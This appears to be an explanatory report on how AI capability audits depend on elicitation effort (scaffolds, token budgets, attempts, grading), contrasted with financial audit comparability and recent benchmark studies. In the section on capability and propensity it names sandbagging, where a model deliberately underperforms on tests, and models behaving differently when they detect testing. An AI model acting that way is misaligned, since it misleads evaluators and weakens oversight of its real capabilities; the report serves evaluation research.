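# How AI audit findings depend on the auditor's skill and elicitation effort

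## What does an AI capability audit measure?

An AI capability audit is a set of tests of what a general-purpose AI model can do. Most audits focus on abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone design a biological weapon, or working for long stretches without human direction. These abilities emerge in training and are not programmed one by one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that a developer does not know what a system can do until someone tests it, and sometimes still does not know after testing.

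Developers run these tests on their own models, usually before release. Government institutes also run them, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). So do private third-party evaluators such as METR, which are independent of the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reserves the word "audit" for assessments by third parties with deep access to non-public information, and applies it to a company's practices as well as its models. A looser usage includes the developer's own tests, since the method is much the same whoever applies it. That method is not yet settled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance released for comment in January 2026, described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

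### From finding to conclusion

An audit finding is what the auditor reports observing, for example that a model solved 38% of a set of hacking tasks under stated conditions. An audit conclusion is the judgement someone draws from that finding, for example that the model is below a danger threshold. Barnett and Thiergart describe how evaluators usually get from a finding to a conclusion. They choose a harm the model could cause, design proxy tasks for it, and try to get the model to do them. If the model can do the tasks, they trigger an action such as holding back the release. If it can't, they conclude that the model is safe in that respect. This last step assumes that the evaluators would have got the model to do the tasks if it were capable of them.

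An example protocol from METR (2024) converts a model's success rates on tasks into a time horizon. METR sorted its tasks into seven levels by how long they take a human, from a few minutes up to 256 hours, with each level four times as long as the one before. The auditor averages the model's success rates within each level, adds the seven averages to get a number L, and calculates the time horizon as 4^L / 60 hours. A model with success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0 gets L = 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours, which is the audit's finding. The auditor then adjusts this figure for improvements that other people might still make to the model and compares the result with a threshold. METR suggested a very conservative threshold of one hour, which the model in this example exceeds. Below that threshold, METR thought a risk of catastrophe greater than 0.1% was unlikely.

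### One test run

In one task from METR's 2024 suite, the model has to repair a faulty Linux server, which takes a human between 15 minutes and an hour.

The auditor starts with a prompt, a text that tells the model what the situation is and how to format its commands. The auditor then gives the model tools. In the simplest agent that METR (2024) built for a companion study, the model could only run terminal commands and execute Python code. A language model on its own only produces text, so the auditor also needs a scaffold (some evaluators say "harness"), the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and act in steps. The scaffold passes each command to the server, returns the output to the model, and prompts it for the next step. Scaffolds vary widely. METR's most elaborate one had the model propose eight actions at every step and carried out the one rated highest by a second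 model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings.

The token budget is the amount of text that the model may read and write in one attempt before the auditor stops it. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. METR allowed 500,000 tokens per task, intending this to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would use.

Then the auditor decides how many attempts to allow and how to count them. Suppose a model repairs the server in 30% of attempts. An auditor who averages over attempts will report 30%. An auditor who allows five independent attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them works (called pass@5) will report about 83%, because the chance of five failures in a row is 0.7^5, or about 17%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so a reader needs to know which one the auditor used.

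Audit results also depend on whether the model's safeguards are active. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal in a test looks much like an inability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends testing models without safeguards that suppress their capabilities, because anyone who steals a model or downloads one that was openly released can easily remove the safeguards.

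The last step is grading. For the server, a short program can check whether the fault is gone. For an essay-like answer, the auditor needs human graders or a second language model with a scoring guide. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises auditors to check a model grader against human judgements on a sample. (The Network joins the institutes of nine countries and the European Union.) The document also lists settings that outsiders are unlikely to think of, such as which company hosts the model, since hosts may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

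### The score belongs to a model and a setup

Most of the choices above are part of elicitation, which is work done after training to bring out what a model can do. It can involve prompts, tools, scaffolds, more compute or fine-tuning (a short extra round of training on the task). Elicitation effort is the staff time, calendar time, compute and money spent on that work. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and cites research in which it had the same effect as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

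An audit score describes a model under a particular elicitation setup. S(m, e) is the average score that an auditor would reach for model m under setup e after a very large number of runs, with the tasks and grading rule fixed. The setup covers the prompt, tools, scaffold, token budget, attempts, safeguards and any fine-tuning. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that when academic research makes a capability claim without giving the setup, the claim is really about a testing configuration. Researchers often omit the setup. Among the full-text articles on reasoning models in the paper's sample, only 21.2% disclosed whether the model's reasoning mode was on or off.

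Which elicitation effort e should count depends on the relevant actor, the person or group whose use of the model the auditor wants to anticipate, with a given level of skill, time and money. Google DeepMind's researchers have in mind the amount of enhancement that "a motivated bad actor would carry out". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades developers' safety policies, quotes one policy that ties the resources used for elicitation to those of the actors in its threat models. The reviewers gave the policy 75% on this item and wanted to know what resources the developer assumed those actors had. Their complaint is fair, because actors differ in how well they build scaffolds, how much they know about the subject, and how much computing power they can afford.

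Let E(A) be all the setups open to relevant actor A. The capability that matters is then

C(m, A) = the maximum of S(m, e) over every e in E(A).

No auditor can try every setup, so the auditor tries a small set T and reports the best score. If T lies inside E(A), the true maximum score in T cannot exceed C(m, A). The reported score is therefore a lower bound on C(m, A), apart from sampling and grading error. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured performance and the performance that better elicitation would reach, which here is C(m, A).

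In an example with invented numbers, a regulator treats a model as dangerous if the relevant actor could get it to solve at least 50% of 100 hacking tasks. The actor could use any of four setups. Two honest auditors each make four attempts at every task in each setup they try, average the results, and happen to measure without error.

| Setup (invented) | Tools and scaffold | Token budget | S(m, e) | Tried by |
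|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | Terminal only | 500,000 | 31% | Both auditors |
| e2 | Terminal only | 2 million | 38% | Auditor A |
| e3 | Terminal and debugger | 2 million | 57% | Auditor B |
| e4 | Terminal, debugger, and a scaffold that reviews failed attempts | 10 million | 72% | Nobody |

Auditor A reports 38% and concludes that the model is below the threshold. Auditor B reports 57% and concludes that it is above. Both findings are correct as lower bounds. The actor could reach 72%, so the elicitation gap is 34 points for Auditor A and 15 points for Auditor B. B's conclusion is right even though B's finding is also too low. A's conclusion is wrong because A treated a lower bound as the most the actor could get. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that, with current methods, tests can establish lower bounds on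 capability but not upper bounds.

The formula leaves out differences in access and changes over time. An auditor may have access that the actor lacks, such as to a version of the model without safeguards. T then extends outside E(A), and the finding may exceed what the actor could do. Auditors often want this because it errs on the side of caution. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes the auditor's team as a stand-in for the human adversary, and suggests that 100 full-time contractors could plausibly stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. But no team can stand in for every researcher who will publish a better scaffold next year. As new scaffolds are published, E(A) grows, so C(m, A) can rise even if the model doesn't change.

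Taking the highest score from several setups can overstate a model's success rate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the true rate is 40% under each of ten setups and that the auditor makes 50 independent attempts in each. Each measured score then has a standard error of about 7 points, and the best of the ten will average about 51%, which is over the threshold by luck alone. Auditors can avoid this by choosing the setup on one batch of tasks and reporting the score on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts failure to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

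### Why two auditors disagree

Different elicitation separated Auditor A from Auditor B. Chance and judgement can do the same.

Audit results depend partly on chance because a model does not give the same answer every time. METR saw large variation between repeated runs with identical agents and prompts, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) splits such variation into inconsistency on the same question and differences between questions. A group of models averaged about 83% on both of two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and the other about logical fallacies. Their answers to any single question were more consistent on the table set, but their scores varied more from one table question to the next. Auditors can reduce the effect of inconsistency by running each question more times, but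 only adding questions reduces the effect of which ones they happened to pick.

This distinction can determine whether a result clears the threshold. Auditor B measured 57% over 400 attempts. If the claim concerns only those 100 tasks, the 95% margin of error is at most about 5 points, so B's result is safely above the 50% threshold. If the claim concerns hacking tasks of that kind in general, the margin could be nearly 10 points, in which case the interval includes 50%.

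Deciding how to count a result takes judgement. METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines separate spurious failures, which the auditor should repair or count as successes, from real ones, which count as failures if they remain at test time. For failures that involve a tradeoff, the guidelines let the evaluator choose between two treatments. Suppose a model succeeds in 47 of 100 attempts, fails in 45, and loses its connection to the test server in 8. An auditor who blames the model for the lost connections reports 47%, while one who calls them spurious and counts them as successes reports 55%. Judgement is also needed after grading, to set the size of the safety margin and choose the relevant actor. Common procedures do little about this so far, since the Network's guide leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope.

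These sources of disagreement need different remedies. Two auditors can grade the same transcripts to find differences in judgement, and repeat each other's setups to see how much of the disagreement is due to chance. The remaining disagreement comes from elicitation, and extra runs will not reduce it. For example, if Auditor A had made 40,000 attempts under e2, A would have reported 38% with great precision.

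### The most a model can do and what it usually does

The discussion so far concerns maximum performance, but some audits measure how a model typically performs or behaves, which requires a different kind of elicitation. A hospital that wants to know how often an assistant gives its staff a wrong answer needs the average over the setups its staff will use, weighted by how often they use each one, rather than the best score a specialist team could reach in six weeks. In the invented table, if 70% of users run e1, 20% run e2, 9% run e3 and 1% run e4, typical performance is about 35%, while the maximum is still 72%.

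The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines elicitation as bringing out capability to the level relevant to the question, which need not be the model's maximum. To measure typical performance, the auditor uses ordinary prompts and tools, and leaves safeguards on if users will have them on. To measure maximum performance, the auditor adapts the prompt to each model, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what the model could do. This makes models harder to compare, since two models tested at their best will usually have had different setups.

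Evaluators also speak of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A model may be able to write working malicious code but almost never do so when an ordinary user asks. The line between capability and propensity is blurry, and the Redwood Research essay admits to having no precise way to draw it. It is blurriest when a model deliberately underperforms on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, because a propensity then lowers the measured capability. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks, treats fine-tuning on the tested task as one protection against sandbagging, because a model would struggle to keep hiding an ability while training pushed it to use that ability. Fine-tuning does not solve a related problem for audits of typical behaviour, which is that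 a model may behave differently with ordinary users than it does when it picks up cues that it is being tested.

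## How comparable are the opinions of financial auditors?

Chance and judgement also affect financial audits, and accountants have worked for about a century on procedures to limit their influence. A financial audit is an independent examination of a company's accounts that ends in a published opinion. If two accounting firms audited the same company, most readers would expect the same opinion from both. Reformers want AI audits to earn similar trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US regulator of accounting firms, so it matters how well that regulator works.

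### What holds two audits together

Most audits of large companies follow either the International Standards on Auditing (ISA), which most countries use, or the standards that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets for audits of listed companies in the United States. Under both, every auditor answers the same question, which is whether the accounts are free of material misstatement. A misstatement is material if it could change the decisions of someone who relies on the accounts. According to *Assessing Control Risk* (Morton and Felix, 1990), auditors give a clean opinion only if they believe the risk of an undetected material error is low enough.

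The standards also divide the work into common steps, though each step leaves something to the auditor.

| Step | ISA | PCAOB | What the auditor must do | What the auditor still decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materiality | 320 | AS 2105 | Set a threshold for errors that matter | The amount |
| Risk assessment | 315 | AS 2110 | Identify where material errors could arise | How high each risk is |
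| Sampling | 530 | AS 2315 | Draw a sample large enough to keep the risk of a wrong inference acceptably low | The sample size |
| Evidence | 500 | AS 1105 | Obtain sufficient appropriate evidence | When the evidence is sufficient |
| Opinion | 700, 705 | AS 3101, AS 3105 | Choose one of four opinions | Which one fits |

A clean (or "unqualified") opinion means the accounts are fair in all material respects. A qualified opinion means they are fair except for a specific matter, an adverse opinion means the accounts as a whole are not fair, and a disclaimer means the auditor could not get enough evidence to form an opinion. Auditors need a licence. A second partner from outside the team reviews the audit of a listed company before the firm signs, and government inspectors later examine some of the files.

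Even the materiality threshold can depend on which rule of thumb the auditor uses. Two common ones are 5% of pre-tax profit and 0.5% of revenue. For a company with a pre-tax profit of $2 million on revenue of $100 million, these give thresholds of $100,000 and $500,000, so an error of $300,000 would be material under the first rule but not the second.

Judgements about risk feed into the amount of testing through a formula known as the audit risk model:

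audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's checks (its internal controls) miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too. Suppose two auditors both accept an audit risk of 5% and put inherent risk at 100%. One thinks the company's controls would miss half of all material errors, so she can accept a detection risk of 10%. The other thinks they would miss a quarter, so he can accept 20%.

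Suppose also that an error becomes material when it affects 2% of the money customers owe the company. Each auditor picks individual dollars of that balance at random and checks the invoices they belong to. If 2% of the dollars are wrong, a sample of n dollars misses all of them with probability 0.98^n. The first auditor therefore needs to check 114 dollars and the second only 80, although both have followed the procedure correctly.

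Two auditors who sampled the same company's accounts differently would probably still give the same opinion, because most companies' accounts contain no material error that either sample would find. Raw agreement is therefore a weak test of how comparable auditors' opinions are. If 97% of companies receive a clean opinion, two auditors who each gave clean opinions to a random 97% of companies would agree 94% of the time. Statisticians use agreement coefficients to correct for this chance agreement.

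### Auditors given the same case

Companies rarely pay for two complete, independent audits of the same accounts, so researchers have mostly studied the judgements that lead up to an opinion. An early example, *Experimental Study of Internal Control Judgments* (Ashton, 1974), examined the consistency of auditors' judgements about internal controls. *A Metaanalysis of Studies on Internal Control Judgments* (Trotman and Wood, 1991) later pooled such experiments.

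Edward Joyce found in 1976 that auditors who rated a company's controls alike might still recommend widely varying amounts of audit work. Mock and Turner (1981), in *Internal accounting control evaluation and auditor judgment*, studied this with more than 200 auditors from about twenty US offices of Peat, Marwick, Mitchell & Co. The firm, a forerunner of KPMG, sponsored the research.

Each auditor received the same audit file for a fictional client and a plan with sample sizes for four tests. One test, for example, was to write to 439 customers to confirm what they owed. The client's controls had improved since the previous year, moderately in one version of the case and strongly in the other. The auditors had about 30 minutes to read the material, 30 to set new sample sizes and 30 to write down their reasons. Some received no guidance on how to decide, while others received written advice,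 a structured form, training in statistical sampling or a review by their manager.

The auditors responded to the improved controls as expected, by relying on them more and testing less. But Mock and Turner saw "a great deal of variability" in both the sample sizes and the reasons for them, even though the auditors worked for one firm, had similar training, and started from the same planned numbers. Auditors from different firms would probably vary more. A smaller sample does not necessarily mean a weaker audit, since an auditor can make up for it with other evidence. The experiment shows that auditors of the same company may put in quite different amounts of effort, but it ended well before the point of forming an opinion, so it does not show how often they would reach different conclusions.

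Morton and Felix say that auditors agree "in principle" if they share an understanding of what evidence to collect and how to weigh it, and "in fact" if they reach the same assessment. Standards are meant to produce agreement in principle in the hope that agreement in fact will follow, but this doesn't always work. Under the American standard that took effect in 1990, an auditor could set control risk at the maximum either because the controls looked weak or because testing them would have been inefficient. Two auditors could then give the same rating and mean different things by it. Morton and Felix asked practising auditors to rate control risk for a hypothetical client, half using the new procedure and half using one based on the old standards. The procedure seemed to affect the ratings, but neither version clearly produced more agreement, and the samples were small.

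Even if the auditors had agreed, their agreement would not have shown that they were right. Morton and Felix point out that the correct decision at each stage of an audit is generally unknown, and that a wrong one may be discovered only after a scandal, if ever. The profession therefore partly uses consensus as a substitute for accuracy. When an audit ends up in court, for example, the defence often relies on expert witnesses who testify that other auditors would have done the same.

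### Firms and partners have their own styles

Accounting firms write detailed in-house rules to limit differences between individual auditors. The rules make auditors within a firm more alike, but each firm has its own. *Auditor Style and Financial Statement Comparability* (Francis, Pinnuck and Watanabe, 2014) tested whether these rules affect clients' accounts. It covered the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) and their predecessors from 1987 to 2011.

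The study compared accruals in pairs of US companies from the same industry and year. Accruals are the part of reported earnings that does not correspond to cash coming in or going out. They include estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, so they leave room for judgement. If audit firms have styles, two companies that share an auditor should have more similar accruals than two with different auditors.

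Companies that shared an auditor had slightly more similar accruals. On average, the accruals of two companies differed by 11.3% of total assets, and sharing an auditor reduced this difference by about 0.1 percentage points. When Francis and colleagues looked at companies that changed auditors, which they consider arguably a stronger test, the effect was closer to 0.4 points, enough to move the median company's operating return on assets by about 5.5%. In a third test, the average gap between two audit firms' effects on accruals was much larger, at 2.6% of assets, but that figure may partly reflect which companies hire which auditor.

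Francis and colleagues cite a case in which an audit firm's style spread to its clients. EY's guidance on a new accounting rule included a sample text in which a company disclaimed the reliability of certain figures it had to disclose. EY's clients were four times as likely as clients of other national firms to make such a statement, and they copied EY's text almost word for word.

The partner in charge of an audit may matter more than the firm. *Audit Partner Style and Financial Statement Comparability*, a later study of the US market, estimates that sharing an audit partner reduces the average difference in companies' abnormal accruals (the part that a company's circumstances don't explain) by 12.59%, compared with 4.4% for sharing a Big Four office. None of these studies compares two audits of the same company, so they measure disagreement between auditors only indirectly. Similar accounts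 could also contain the same errors. Baugh and Schmardebeck, in *Auditor Style and Common Disclosure Issues*, warn that a firm that centralises its decisions can pass on one mistake to many clients.

### What inspectors find

PCAOB inspections come closer to a second opinion on the same audit. Inspectors visit the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least once every three years, and examine a selection of their audits. The most serious findings appear in Part I.A of the public report. They mean that, in the inspectors' view, the firm signed its opinion without sufficient appropriate evidence to support it.

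Inspectors made such a finding in 46% of the audits they examined across all firms in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. The Big Four's combined rate was lower, rising from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then falling to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* shows that firms working to the same standards still differed in 2025, with rates from 5% at Deloitte and EY to 13% at KPMG, and 34% and 33% at the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that inspectors found faults in 66% of audits of brokerage firms.

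A deficiency means that, in the inspectors' view, the auditor's evidence did not justify the opinion. The accounts may still have been right, and another auditor might have given the same opinion. Inspectors choose most audits by risk, so these rates do not represent audits in general. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, also says that inspection findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

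The fall to 8% may also reflect a change in the inspectors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the chance that random variation explains the improvement on 2024 at 1 in 14,000. The earlier trend would have given a rate of 14% to 17%. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one member of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. Its author suspects that the board or the Commission removed some findings, but admits that this is speculation about a confidential process. The Center for Audit Quality takes the lower rates as a sign of real progress. The public reports can't show which explanation is right, because a deficiency rate depends on both the inspectors' strictness and the auditors' work.

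### Two kinds of extra effort

Working harder mostly makes a financial auditor more confident about records that already exist, but an AI auditor who works harder can change the performance being measured. In the sampling example, where 2% of the dollars are wrong, doubling the sample from 114 dollars to 228 raises the chance of finding at least one wrong dollar from 90% to 99% without changing the error rate. In the invented hacking audit, better elicitation would have raised the same model's score from 38% to 72%.

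The most a relevant actor can get out of a model is also a fixed fact, and more elicitation brings the auditor closer to it. But the AI auditor knows much less than the financial auditor about what he may have missed. The financial auditor draws at random from a list of the recorded items, so she can calculate the chance of overlooking an error of a given size. The AI auditor has no list of the setups open to the actor, and the ones he tries are not a random sample, so after three setups he has no comparable formula for the chance that a fourth would double the score.

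A financial auditor's subject is also more stable, because her opinion covers a period that has ended. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, changes to an AI model, its software or its use can make an audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

The contrast is weaker when managers commit fraud. The sampling calculation assumes that the auditor recognises a false record when she sees one, but she won't recognise a good forgery however many records she checks. A sample of recorded debts also can't reveal a debt that managers left out. Whether she finds the fraud depends on her skill and on where she thinks to look. Finding nothing is then much like failing to elicit a capability from a sandbagging model. Morton and Felix quote earlier researchers on management fraud who wanted auditors to assess how thorough and reliable their own procedures were, as well as the evidence those procedures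 turned up.

Auditors' opinions are even less comparable on valuations, where there may be no record that settles the answer. An asset that is expected to earn $10 million a year forever is worth $125 million at a discount rate of 8% and $100 million at 10%. Two competent auditors may accept different rates, and further work may only produce better arguments for each rate. The auditor's work can also change the accounts, because companies often correct errors or revise estimates before publication when an auditor objects.

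Going-concern judgements are the least like checking records. The auditor has to forecast whether the company can stay in business, usually over about the next year. The auditor's opinion can also affect whether the forecast comes true, since lenders who read that the company may fail might refuse to renew its loans.

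## How much do the scaffold and the token budget change a result?

In the invented hacking audit, one model scored from 31% to 72% depending on the setup. Real models show differences of this size on some tasks and almost none on others.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites an early measurement by Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavier elicitation. This result is now mainly of historical interest because developers have long since replaced the model. So is the estimate that elicitation can equal five to twenty times more training compute, because an auditor can't use it to predict how many points a score will move. More recent experiments keep the model and the tasks fixed and vary the setup.

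### Three scaffolds on the same questions

Starace tested five models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Three were from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, from most to least capable), and the other two were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 harder ones from Level 2, with three attempts at each question. Starace registered the hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

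Each model worked in three scaffolds. In ReAct, a common baseline, the model alternates between reasoning and acting, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last one. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the model writes a plan, carries it out with tools, and then judges the answer, which it can send back for more work. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a plan without access to tools and then follows it in a fresh conversation.

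The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Level 2. The figures in brackets leave out runs that failed because of a software fault.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 (50.7) | 22.5 (24.5) | 20.2 (26.2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 (74.4) | 59.7 (71.0) | 9.7 (22.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 (83.7) | 65.5 (82.4) | 14.0 (27.9) |
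| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 |

The study's headline result, the 28-point gap for Opus, leaves out failed runs. Anthropic's servers had begun to return an error code that the company's own published software could not read, which ended 314 runs, all in the two planning scaffolds. Counting the failed runs as wrong answers reduces the gap for Opus to 14 points. Leaving them out is fair only if they would have gone as well as the others. The fault struck after the software had trimmed older material from a conversation, so it may have hit long runs on hard questions more often. If so, the true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

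The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct kept the default set, with a web browser and no text editor, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of structure with the effect of tools. The two planning scaffolds had the same tools, so comparing them shows the effect of structure alone. For Opus, the model in the headline result, their Level 2 scores differed by only 1.3 points with failed runs excluded, well within the margin of error. But Haiku scored 26 points higher with the planner-actor-rater scaffold, and Gemini scored 11 points higher with the other one, so structure alone can change a score a great deal for some models.

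The results led Starace to reject an initial prediction that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models, since a capable model should need less help. On Level 1, excluding failed runs, the gaps shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but on Level 2 they were 26, 22 and 28. A statistical test confirmed that the scaffold's effect differed between models, but Opus gained more from the planning scaffolds than most of the others did.

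The rejection is less secure than it looks because it relies on comparisons with ReAct, which has different tools. Between the two scaffolds with equal tools, the difference on Level 2 fell from 26 points for Haiku to 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus, as Starace had predicted. Gemini's 11-point difference doesn't fit that pattern, and five models are too few to settle the matter. An auditor can't assume that a strong model will do equally well in any scaffold, but the study doesn't show that the choice of scaffold matters more as models improve.

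Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off because the cost of reasoning was hard to predict, although the registered plan had it on. A scaffold that makes the model plan first may partly replace the reasoning the model would otherwise do itself. The gaps could therefore be smaller when reasoning is on, as it is in normal use.

More expensive setups did not reliably elicit better performance. On Level 2, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-then-executor, but it was the least accurate scaffold for every model except Haiku. Gemini with planner-then-executor had the highest accuracy of any combination and the lowest cost, at $0.23 per correct answer, compared with $1.20 for Sonnet with planner-actor-rater.

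### Two scores for one model on one day

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the organisation ARC Prize in September 2026, reports a larger difference. ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's benchmark of simple games without instructions, in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry notes from one move to the next, but it has to decide what to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and replaces older parts of a long conversation with a shorter version (compaction).

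The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, "max" for the lower score and "high" for the higher one. When both harnesses used the same setting, the Provider Adapter scored 36 points higher than the Standard harness at "max" (98.6% vs. 62.7%) and 45 points higher at "high" (99.9% vs. 54.8%). With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter and 35.2% in the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter also cost less at "max", about $17,000 compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness.

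OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rises from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support its explanation.

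ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it lets readers compare models from different developers under the same conditions. For an audit of what someone could get a model to do, the Provider Adapter score is more relevant, since OpenAI offers the same features to its customers. It is a mistake to compare a score from one harness with a score from the other. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many news outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was still far better, but more than a third of the apparent improvement came from the change of harness.

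### Models trained for one scaffold

OpenAI attributes the low scores partly to a mismatch with training, where its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning in view. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) found a similar dependence in openly available models. They took models that other groups had fine-tuned for programming and ran them in several scaffolds on the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified.

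One of these models, Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, was fine-tuned on examples collected in a scaffold called OpenHands. Its published score in OpenHands is 49.7%. It solved 46.0% of the problems in Claude Code, 35.8% in OpenCode and 20.4% in mini-swe-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines that only lets the model run terminal commands. The base model scored between 14.0% and 27.6% across the same four scaffolds. Fine-tuning raised the best score but also more than doubled the gap between the best and worst scores, from 13.6 to 29.3 percentage points.

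Some of the low scores had little to do with ability. Another fine-tuned model scored 52.6% in OpenHands but only 8.4% in OpenCode, because it wrote its commands in a format OpenCode could not read, so most of them never ran. An auditor would see this by reading a few transcripts, but might conclude from the score alone that the model was a poor programmer.

Changing the prompt made much less difference. When Thangarajah and colleagues asked two of the models to write a short plan before starting, the models' scores rose by about two points in both Claude Code and OpenCode. A gain of that size could be chance in any one comparison on 500 problems, though scores rose in all four comparisons.

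### Where the scaffold matters less

Comparisons between models could still hold after a change of scaffold if the change mostly raised or lowered all their scores together. Ndzomga (2026), as summarised by Starace, found something close to this with 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Predictions of a model's absolute score became less accurate when the scaffold changed, but the ranking of the models stayed stable.

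Starace's results partly agree. If failed runs count as wrong answers, the five models finish in the same order in ReAct and in the planner-actor-rater scaffold, and only the top two change places in the third scaffold. But if failed runs are left out, Opus ranks third in ReAct and first in the planner-actor-rater scaffold. A stable ranking helps someone choose between models, but an auditor deciding whether one model is above a danger threshold needs its absolute score.

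*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that scaffolds had small average effects on tests of how models behave. The study tested six models on four benchmarks, which measured social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Gringras put the questions to each model directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. Two of the scaffolds, ReAct and a multi-agent one, each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin Gringras had set in advance for treating results as equivalent.

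The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the average by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model, and combines the answers. It usually dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so the copies answered open-ended questions instead. Gringras then tried a version that gave each copy the whole question, and the effect almost disappeared. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without this version.

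The format of the question mattered more. Switching the same items from multiple choice to open-ended raised the score on sycophancy by 19.6 points and on bias by 4.8, and lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 9.2. Part of these differences may come from the grading, since a program graded the multiple-choice answers and a language model graded the open-ended ones.

According to Gringras, the scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. A share that small can still reflect a meaningful effect, because individual pass-or-fail answers vary a great deal for other reasons. If three-quarters of all answers pass, a seven-point drop in one of four setups accounts for about 0.5% of the variation. Averages can also hide opposite effects. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points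 and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

These results are compatible with the large gaps on GAIA and ARC-AGI-3 because the tasks are very different. A model can answer a question about bias in a single response, so a scaffold makes little difference if it passes the question on intact. A GAIA question may need a dozen searches, and an ARC-AGI-3 game requires the model to remember what it has learned over many moves. Tests for dangerous capabilities such as hacking resemble these longer tasks.

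### What a larger token budget adds

A scaffold that manages long conversations well helps little if the auditor stops the run early. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular reported tests with much larger token budgets than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes runs of up to 50 million tokens on a set of hacking tasks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the models solve about another 8% of the tasks. With the 50-million-token limit, the average run cost about $10 and none cost more than $60.

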